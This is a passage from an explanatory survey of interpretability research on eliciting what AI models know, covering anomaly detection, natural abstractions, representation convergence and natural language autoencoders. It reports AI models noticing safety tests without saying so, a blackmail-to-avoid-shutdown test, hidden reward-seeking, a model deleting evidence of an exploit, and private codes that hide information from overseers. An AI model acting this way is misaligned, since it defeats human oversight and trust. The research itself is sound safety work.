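*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness along with two others. The methods included some that learn from easy questions and then answer hard ones, as the reporter is supposed to do. None of the methods performed reliably on all three challenges. The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), gives an example using political statements. When the prompt asked whether the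 statements were factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The exception was a method that combined the answers of a group of probes.

All these studies have to use questions that somebody can settle, because researchers need to know the right answers to score a probe. The tests can reveal probes that fail, but a probe that passes them all could still be reporting what well-informed people would believe.

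### The usual reason for a diamond on camera

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) suggests a way to avoid translation. Developers would collect many cases in which the diamond appears on camera and is definitely there. They would then find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases, such as that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. In a new case, an algorithm would check whether the same explanation still accounts for the forecast. If a thief had rigged the camera, the image would have a different cause, and the algorithm would raise an alarm. The algorithm could do this without a concept of a diamond because it would only need to distinguish one cause from another.

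The Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells switch on and off, provides a small test case. A pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If two sensors are 50 cells apart along a diagonal, a single glider triggers the second one 200 steps after the first. Two separate gliders could produce the same readings by coincidence. An algorithm that has been given only single-glider cases should detect that the readings have a different cause this time.

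Early tests on language models gave mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried several detectors on models trained to make systematic errors under certain conditions. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers think such methods may be good enough when little is at stake.

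### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center does not expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for. According to its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use it to estimate something about the network's behaviour. On this view, much of the ontology claim and the comprehension claim is right, but neither rules out a useful analysis of the network.

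One use would be to estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three together is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone who only ran the model would need about 10¹⁸ trials to measure this. Someone who knew about the three failures could measure each one separately with about three million trials in total.

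The centre wants estimates that follow from how a network works, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and an initial analysis suggests that its average output is 0. A researcher tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. The centre's estimate would be only 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until someone found a reason in the network's structure for the other outputs to be 1 as well. The lower estimate is sensible if the network may have learned to behave well on the inputs that people test.

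The centre's standard for success is to at least match sampling. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. The centre conjectures that, with the right explanation, an estimate can be at least this accurate for the same computing time. It also hopes to find the explanation during training, using about as much computing as the training itself. The explanation would then be ready when the model was, which would address the lag claim.

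Some calculations of this kind are simple. If the input to a ReLU unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the unit's average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without any test runs. An estimate from averaging 100 runs would typically be off by about 0.06. For a whole network, the centre's method carries averages, variances and more complicated correlations forward from layer to layer.

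### Progress by 2026

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that this approach beats sampling on wide networks with random weights. Such networks have not learned anything, so the result is little evidence about trained models. AIcrowd, a platform running a contest with the centre to improve the methods, says that they also break down as networks get deeper and that matching the result on trained networks is "remarkably hard".

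The Alignment Research Center has also published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks that it lists as uninterpreted, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who is back as executive director, writes that explaining them would be "a huge milestone". Researchers have interpreted a much larger network, which adds modulo 113 and has over 200,000 weights, but they applied a looser standard than Christiano's. He wants an account that captures everything a network has learned and predicts how often it is right. Wu and colleagues similarly demanded proofs about accuracy in the dispute over group multiplication.

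Christiano describes the plan as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one for surprising results in their fields. He gives less than even odds that finding it is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance of achieving the centre's most ambitious goals before AI overtakes the centre's researchers at about 10 percent.

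Detecting unusual causes is the part of the programme that bears most directly on the vault, but it is also the least developed. Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

### Objections to the programme

Critics doubt that an algorithm could separate bad causes from harmless new ones. Suppose a thief attacks with a type of drill that never appeared in the training cases, and the AI system stops it in a new way. The diamond is on camera because it is still in the vault, but the explanation may differ from the usual one. An algorithm that raises an alarm in this case may do so constantly, but making it more tolerant may let tampering through. The algorithm could also miss bad behavior that has a familiar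 cause, since a system that always does whatever will gain it power could behave well in training and badly later for the same underlying reason.

Another objection is that a finished network could hide its workings. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. Winer concedes analysing the weights would be hopeless if someone had scrambled a network this way. The centre therefore plans to watch the network throughout training and record each structure as it forms. The objection is about the worst case, and there is no evidence here that ordinary training scrambles a network so completely.

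A commenter on Christiano's post argues that a complete explanation would not show which parts of the computation matter for human purposes. Whether an assistant has served someone well depends on what that person wanted and on the circumstances, and neither is in the weights. This is a serious objection to using the explanations to judge good behaviour in general. It has less force in the vault thought experiment, because whether a diamond has left a building does not depend on anyone's values.

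Even there, people would have to put their question in a form the algorithm can use. In the discussion below his post, Christiano explains that if a chess program meant to lose a game, the algorithm would lower its estimate of the program's chance of winning, but it would never report that the program is "not trying". For a dangerous AI system, developers could ask for the probability that an incident would look terrible if they investigated it. Christiano thinks answering such questions would resolve most of the difficulty, but he admits that a system could take over in a way investigators would not notice. The estimate would then stay low, just as the human simulator goes on answering "yes" when the camera shows a perfect fake.

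## Tests of whether different minds form the same concepts

The vault thought experiment leaves open whether a very capable system would contain anything that corresponds to a diamond. Defenders of interpretability reply that people think in terms of diamonds, trees and temperatures because these concepts help them predict what will happen, and that a machine that has to predict the same world should arrive at many of the same concepts.

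### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but temperature and pressure summarise nearly everything needed to predict how the air will affect a balloon. The hypothesis is that most parts of the world have short summaries like this, that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of learners would form roughly the same ones. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes to test these claims. Its most ambitious goal is an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and write them in a standard format.

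If the hypothesis is true, the worst case in the vault should not arise in practice. The research proposal *Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions* makes this connection and says the hypothesis would limit how hard it is to translate between a model's concepts and ours.

In a set of slides, Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. This is a good argument that short summaries exist, but a weaker one that every learner would choose the same summaries. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts only the first claim, that useful abstractions exist, because competing scientific schools suggest that a phenomenon can have more than one good theory. Chemists, for instance, have several definitions of an acid. The commenter is still optimistic, because researchers might collect enough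 of a machine's useful abstractions to include the human ones.

### When one concept determines another

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when translation between two sets of concepts is possible. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, which neither agent observes directly. If X₁ and X₂ are two batches of flips of the same coin, the latent variable might be the coin's bias.

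A latent Λ satisfies the mediation condition if it accounts for everything the observations have in common. Once an agent knows Λ, seeing X₁ no longer helps to predict X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

It satisfies the redundancy condition if either observation alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas is approximately natural. It can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant one.

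Under the theorem, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's if hers is natural and his satisfies mediation. Bob's concepts can otherwise be arbitrarily strange. When Bob's latent is fixed at one value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, since both give Alice's latent. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so each value of Bob's latent determines a single value of Alice's.

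Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, because once X₁ is known, looking at it again reveals nothing more about X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition.

### Two batches of coin flips

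Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of uncertainty. If mediation is exact and each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about it.

In one example, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Bob thinks about the coin in terms of its bias, while Carol thinks only about which side comes up more often.

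Bob's concept satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. Carol's is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same winner. If the chance of heads is 0.6, a batch contains about 600 heads, give or take 15, so tails almost never wins. The batches are likely to have different winners only when the bias is close to one half. Averaged over all possible biases, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits, compared with one bit before any flips.

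Much smaller batches make the guarantee useless. With one flip per batch, the two results agree only two thirds of the time, so knowing one leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the other. The theorem then allows up to 1.84 bits of uncertainty, which exceeds the 1 bit that a coin flip can hold. A concept is safe to translate when the world contains plenty of repeated evidence for it.

Translation works in only one direction here. Someone who knows the coin's bias can usually name the winner, but can't tell a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9 just by knowing that heads won. This is encouraging if people are in Carol's position and a machine is in Bob's, because the machine's richer concept still determines the human one.

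However, the theorem does not guarantee that the translation is simple. Bob could store the bias in encrypted form, and Carol's concept would still be a function of his. The direct translator in the vault example may likewise be too complicated for training to favour. A perfect fake image also breaks the redundancy condition, because the footage alone no longer shows whether the diamond is there. Other pairs of observations, such as measurements of the diamond's two halves, might satisfy the condition, but someone would have to find them.

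The theorem also does not prove that minds will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitive reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains what two observations have in common, so a system that can carry only limited information should tend to store it. It is also the largest summary available from each observation alone, so a system with unreliable inputs should tend to keep track of it. Whether trained networks do this is an empirical question.

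### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known evidence that different minds form the same concepts comes from comparisons between neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows. On this view, pictures and text are different shadows of the same world, and better models recover more of that world.

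Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks might form similar representations. The more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger networks can come closer to the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which keeps large ones from learning needlessly complicated alternatives.

They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Some training methods teach a network to make two things similar if they often occur together, so that

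similarity of a and b = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + a constant

Suppose sand and the sea each appear in 10 percent of scenes, and appear together in 4 percent. That is four times as often as they would by chance, so the formula gives log 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. If photographs and written descriptions both record every scene completely, the frequencies are the same in both, so a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities. The proof requires each picture and each description to correspond to exactly one state of the world. Huh and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

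### Two ways to measure similarity

Researchers cannot compare two networks' activations number by number, because each network has its own directions and often a different number of them. Instead, they compare how each network arranges the same set of items. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model pictures and the language model the captions.

Nearest-neighbour overlap takes each item, finds the k items closest to it in each network, and counts how many appear in both sets:

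overlap = average over items of (shared neighbours / k)

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the similarities between all pairs of items. Let K be the table of these similarities in one network and L the table in the other, both calculated after subtracting the average activation. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, but they can disagree badly. Suppose two networks each place six words on a line:

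| Word | Position in network A | Position in network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 10 |
| dog | 1 | 11 |
| car | 10 | 0 |
| lorry | 11 | 1 |
| oak | 20 | 20 |
| pine | 21 | 21 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. CKA is only 0.25, because network A puts the vehicles between the animals and the trees, while network B puts the animals in the middle.

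Huh and colleagues mainly measured similarity between models by nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models when compared on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. But the highest score in this comparison was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

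### The dispute of 2026

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. The CKA similarity score between two unrelated sets of activations rises with the number of activations per item, so wider networks score higher. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer networks give 900 chances of a high score, and two 60-layer networks give 3,600.

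To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole comparison many times. They took a score τ that the shuffled data rarely exceeded and made it the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

Calibration lowers a raw score of 0.5 to 0.17 if τ is 0.4. It also reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its linear CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The corresponding correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

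Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be just another vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it fell much less between pairs of vision models or pairs of language models. In a larger collection, the vision model's closest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased k, the number of neighbours compared, in proportion to the size of the collection.

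Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions did not close the gap, and they stopped helping at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer went with closer agreement with vision models, although the trend partly held for tests of text prediction and common sense.

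Other researchers think the conflict comes from comparing different things. Nearest-neighbour overlap depends on which items are closest to each other, while CKA also depends on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested relations on a global scale by linking all the items in each network with the shortest possible total length of links. More capable networks shared more of these links, but the trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths.

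Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank these measures by how much agreement each requires. Two networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but two networks can agree on neighbours and still differ on distances. They attribute the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to it in a larger collection. They also found that about 88 percent of the links shared between networks join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global test of relations mostly repeats the local one.

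They also questioned the calibration. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, while for the Pythia family the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. The families differed because the chance level of the best-matching layers rose faster than the real scores in some of them. When they calibrated the score at a fixed layer instead, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The LLaMA-1 result is weak evidence by itself because it covers only three model sizes.

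Neighbour overlap has a similar weakness. When Shi and colleagues scaled the activations in a different standard way, the correlation between overlap and model size in one model family went from 0.84 to −0.92. Networks clearly share more neighbours than they would by chance, but it is much less certain that this agreement grows with capability. That uncertainty matters for the ontology claim, which is about systems more capable than any in these studies.

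### Similar activations and different reasoning

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters with each other, using 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. As a control, it also compared untrained networks. The untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

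Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their shared design and from the questions. A high similarity score between two language models is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the same concepts. However, the trained models' scores ranged from 0.274 in late layers to 0.944 in middle ones, so their average depends heavily on which layers are included. The result is also less relevant to comparisons between vision and language, because a shared design is unlikely to make two untrained networks match pictures with the right captions.

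Usama and Chang then divided each trained model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that models process a question in similar ways but reason about it differently. Some of the drop may instead occur because the last layers also convert activations into scores for each model's own vocabulary.

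The models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). If similarity came from a shared grasp of reality, they should be more alike on the questions they got right. This was true only in mathematics, with 0.76 for hard questions and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones, while there are many ways to reason well about science or everyday events. This fits the evidence from modular addition, where networks that looked different seem to share a strategy.

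For interpretability, this implies that an explanation of how one model processes its input may apply to another model, but an explanation of how it reaches a decision may not. Usama and Chang warn that models can agree as easily by making the same mistakes as by being right.

### Concepts learned from people

These language models all learned from human writing, and people also chose what to photograph and how to describe it, so the models may share our concepts because they copied them. *Reality and Practice* points out that, in the idealised proof, the models converge on how often things occur together in the data. If the data leave something out, the models can agree perfectly without representing it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may introduce a related bias, because they often aim to build systems that think like people and may discard designs that do not.

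Defenders can answer that it hardly matters for safety why a model has human concepts. If it learned them from human text, researchers can use them whether or not an alien civilisation would have formed the same ones. The proposal to study natural abstractions in language models cites this training as an additional reason to expect faithful models of human values. But this reason is less secure than the original hypothesis, because concepts copied from people could fade as a system learns more from its own trial and error. Concepts that reflect the structure of the world should survive any training that rewards good predictions.

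AlphaZero is better evidence for the original hypothesis, because it learned roughly what the chess pieces are worth without seeing a human game. However, people invented chess, and its rules are the same for every player. A system that predicts the physical effects of actions, like the one in the vault, would be a more relevant test. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have barely studied convergence in such systems. The strongest image classifiers resemble the primate visual cortex less than weaker ones do, which is some reason to doubt convergence.

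### What similarity leaves undecided

Even perfect agreement between two networks would not settle what their activations represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose something in a network responds to dogs, but also to horses in poor light. It might represent dogs, in which case its responses to horses are errors, or it might represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light", in which case they are correct. A second network with the same pattern of responses would be equally ambiguous.

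In the vault example, too, two predictors could agree completely because both represent what the camera will show, and neither measure of similarity would reveal whether they also represent the diamond. Landau and Keren think researchers have to find out what a representation does inside the system, including which parts use it and how it contributes to success. That requires intervening on the network, so comparing models cannot replace interpretability.

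Shared broad categories may be enough for some purposes, such as finding where a model represents people or money. But many safety questions depend on finer distinctions, such as whether a misleading answer is a lie or an honest mistake. If the disagreement that Koepke and colleagues found within categories also applies to concepts like honesty, a model could agree with people on clear cases but differ on the ones that matter most. Their evidence concerns pictures and captions, so those concepts would still need to be tested.

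A more basic limit is that shared concepts do not help people understand the concepts that only the machine has. Huh and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to systems that must do well at many tasks, and say that a specialised system may rely on shortcuts detached from reality. An electronic nose could be one such system. The search for concepts found only in AlphaZero suggests that general systems can also go beyond human knowledge.

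Defenders can respond that a natural concept should be learnable by people too, even if a machine finds it first. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem supports this when people already predict the same observations as well as the machine does. In that case, if the machine's latent is natural, any latent with which people fully explain those observations determines it. But a new concept is often valuable because it allows predictions that people cannot yet make. Suppose a machine discovers that two sets of coin flips, which everyone believed came from different coins, came from the same one. People still expect the two sets to be unrelated, so their predictions differ from the machine's, and the theorem does not apply until they learn enough to make the same predictions themselves.

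## AI systems that explain AI systems

In response to Olah's forecast, Hubinger said that AI could supply the labour and intelligence that people lack. Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to produce or check explanations of a model's internals. If AI only takes over tedious work, it mainly helps answer the complexity and lag claims. To answer the comprehension and ontology claims, it also has to translate what it finds into terms people can understand.

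In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain single neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what they had in common. It then used only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each word, and the score measured how well the prediction matched the real activity. Most explanations scored poorly. Even a high score had limited value, because the test cannot distinguish an explanation that captures what a neuron does from one that is merely correlated with it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out this limitation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged it.

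The research group EleutherAI later considered a more ambitious use of such labels. If every latent in a sparse autoencoder had a good label, a language model could simulate the latents from their labels, and researchers could put the simulated activations back into the original model. But a sparse autoencoder loses part of each activation even before anyone labels its latents.

### Turning an activation into English

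Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activations in text instead of using a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbalizer receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, ‖h − ĥ‖², the same reconstruction error that a sparse autoencoder uses. The paper reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is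 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean activation.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it chooses words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely.

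An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers gave both models a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After the warm start, the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Joint training raised the figure to between 60 and 80 percent for three Claude models. The gain grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each improvement of the same size multiplies the training needed.

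The reconstruction error does not reward readable English. The text stays readable because of the warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the resulting style. The explanations therefore begin by imitating one model's guesses about another, and training keeps whatever helps the reconstructor.

### Signs that Claude knew about the tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, to check whether the model recognised safety tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from Claude's response in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A second model judged whether each explanation indicated awareness of a test, and a single positive flagged the transcript. Two of the researchers judged 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the second model 97 percent of the time.

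The method flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Claude never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, and less than 1 percent for real conversations that users had agreed to share.

With 50 chances per transcript, rare false alarms add up. If one explanation in 1,000 wrongly indicated awareness, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

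1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

The researchers therefore needed a comparison, and chose the 5 percent threshold after the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's own coding work. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method can flag a transcript for discussing tests even when the model does not believe it is being tested.

Nobody can observe what Claude believes, so the researchers tried three manipulations that ought to change it:

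- They compared evaluations with real use, and the method found more awareness in the evaluations.
- They steered the model with the difference in activations between a prompt saying it was undergoing testing and a matched prompt that did not. On all six evaluations where they steered in both directions, adding this vector raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- They had Claude rewrite test questions to look more natural. A formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help reading the result. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

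Šekrst and Geld accept that some state inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object that the state might instead represent artificial prompts or benchmark formatting, since a representation of either would respond to these changes in the same way. The steering test may not answer this objection, even though its vector came from an explicit statement about testing. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may have described only what they had put in. A better test would use prompts that look artificial but come with good evidence that they are real.

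For some safety purposes, it hardly matters whether a model's internal distinction between tests and real use counts as a belief, because the model can behave differently in each either way. But finding little awareness of being tested is poor evidence that a model suspects nothing. On a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the method found less awareness than Claude expressed openly. Even tokens right next to Claude's stated suspicion produced explanations that did not mention it.

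### Editing an explanation

Interventions provide a more direct check. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends with "grab it", and the model usually finished the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the second line began, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. With Δ as the difference between the two, they changed the model's own activation at that point to

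h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". It switched to the planned rhymes about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is good evidence that the activation affects the rhyme, but weaker evidence that the explanation describes a plan. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the model's instructions rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, without naming any number, and the resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did. Šekrst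 and Geld still see several possible readings, because a representation of the instructions would respond to the edit just as a belief about rewards would. The result is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's behaviour on the public version of Claude.

The method has been most convincing where it led to findings that people could check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had classified the user early on as a Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. An AI auditor was also better at finding a goal planted in a test model when the auditor could read such explanations.

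Anthropic has continued to use the method. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.8 found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. The paper also describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that exploited a security flaw and then deleted the evidence. The explanations described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection.

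### False details

Many of the specific claims in these explanations are false. One explanation for a passage on Korean historical records included a source that the passage never mentions. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Broad themes are right more often than details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for themes and look for independent evidence.

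Šekrst and Geld explain why training might not remove such errors. Suppose an explanation contains two claims, that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The second, which is the one a safety researcher cares about, could then be false without making the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But these claims were all about the input text, which anyone can check, and the effect was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

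*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests explanations of a model's activations by reversing one claim at a time. The explanations came from a published autoencoder for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, and the activations could be reconstructed well from them. Yet reversing a claim made a detectable difference to the reconstruction for only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. The true figure is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28 percent of the time. Still, the reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the reconstruction depends mostly on the general topic.

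Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether explanations help a reader tell a true account of a conversation from a false one that differs in one or two claims. The gain was how far the evidence moved the reader from the score with shuffled evidence towards a perfect score. For example, if shuffled explanations gave a score of 0.50 and the right ones 0.56, the gain would be 12 percent. A language model judging the accounts gained 12 percent from the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B's conversations and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B's. With the transcript itself, the same judge gained 92 to 100 percent. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58 to 74 percent for Qwen.

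Reading a transcript will always be the better way to learn what it says. The method is more useful for learning about the model's processing, so Denamganaï also tested whether explanations reveal that a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this in the activations of both models, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. In a similar test on another model, Bazzani and Mossing found that results improved early in training and then leveled off. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint. The probe's success is some evidence against this, although it comes from different models.

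More encouragingly, Bazzani and Mossing also found that the open model Qwen3-8B was better at inferring a blogger's age group, a book's period, or an essay writer's native language when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. This held for almost every wording of the question. The autoencoder had drawn out knowledge that the model did not report when asked, though the verbalizer may have added inferences. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the explanations would add little for anyone who has a stronger model. Drawing out what a model knows would be more useful for the most capable system, because there is no stronger model to consult.

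### Private codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a language of their own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it likely that enough optimisation would eventually produce text that only the reconstructor can decode, though they have not seen this in their main runs. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. Training can favour such a language because it can carry more information than English. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token description could carry about 8,300 bits, and ordinary English uses only a fraction of that because most sequences of tokens are not sentences.

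Readable text can hide a code too. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "honest" wherever it should write "deceptive", and the reverse, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but the text would mislead a human reader wherever either word appeared. Denamganaï proves a general version of this and concludes that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

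Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the explanations by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information was not hidden in word choice or order. But these tests would miss a swap of meanings, because if "honest" stood for "deceptive" in an explanation, its French translation would too.

Replacing the reconstructor is a better test, because a new one has not learned the code. Dingeto did this in an artificial setting where the true content of every activation was known. Standard training had produced private codes in all five runs. With an independent reconstructor, reconstruction depended much less on the false, coded wording and just as much on true claims. In the published autoencoders, Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in Gemma's but not in Qwen's. Private codes are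 therefore a real risk, but they do not explain most of the false details people see today.

### Activation oracles

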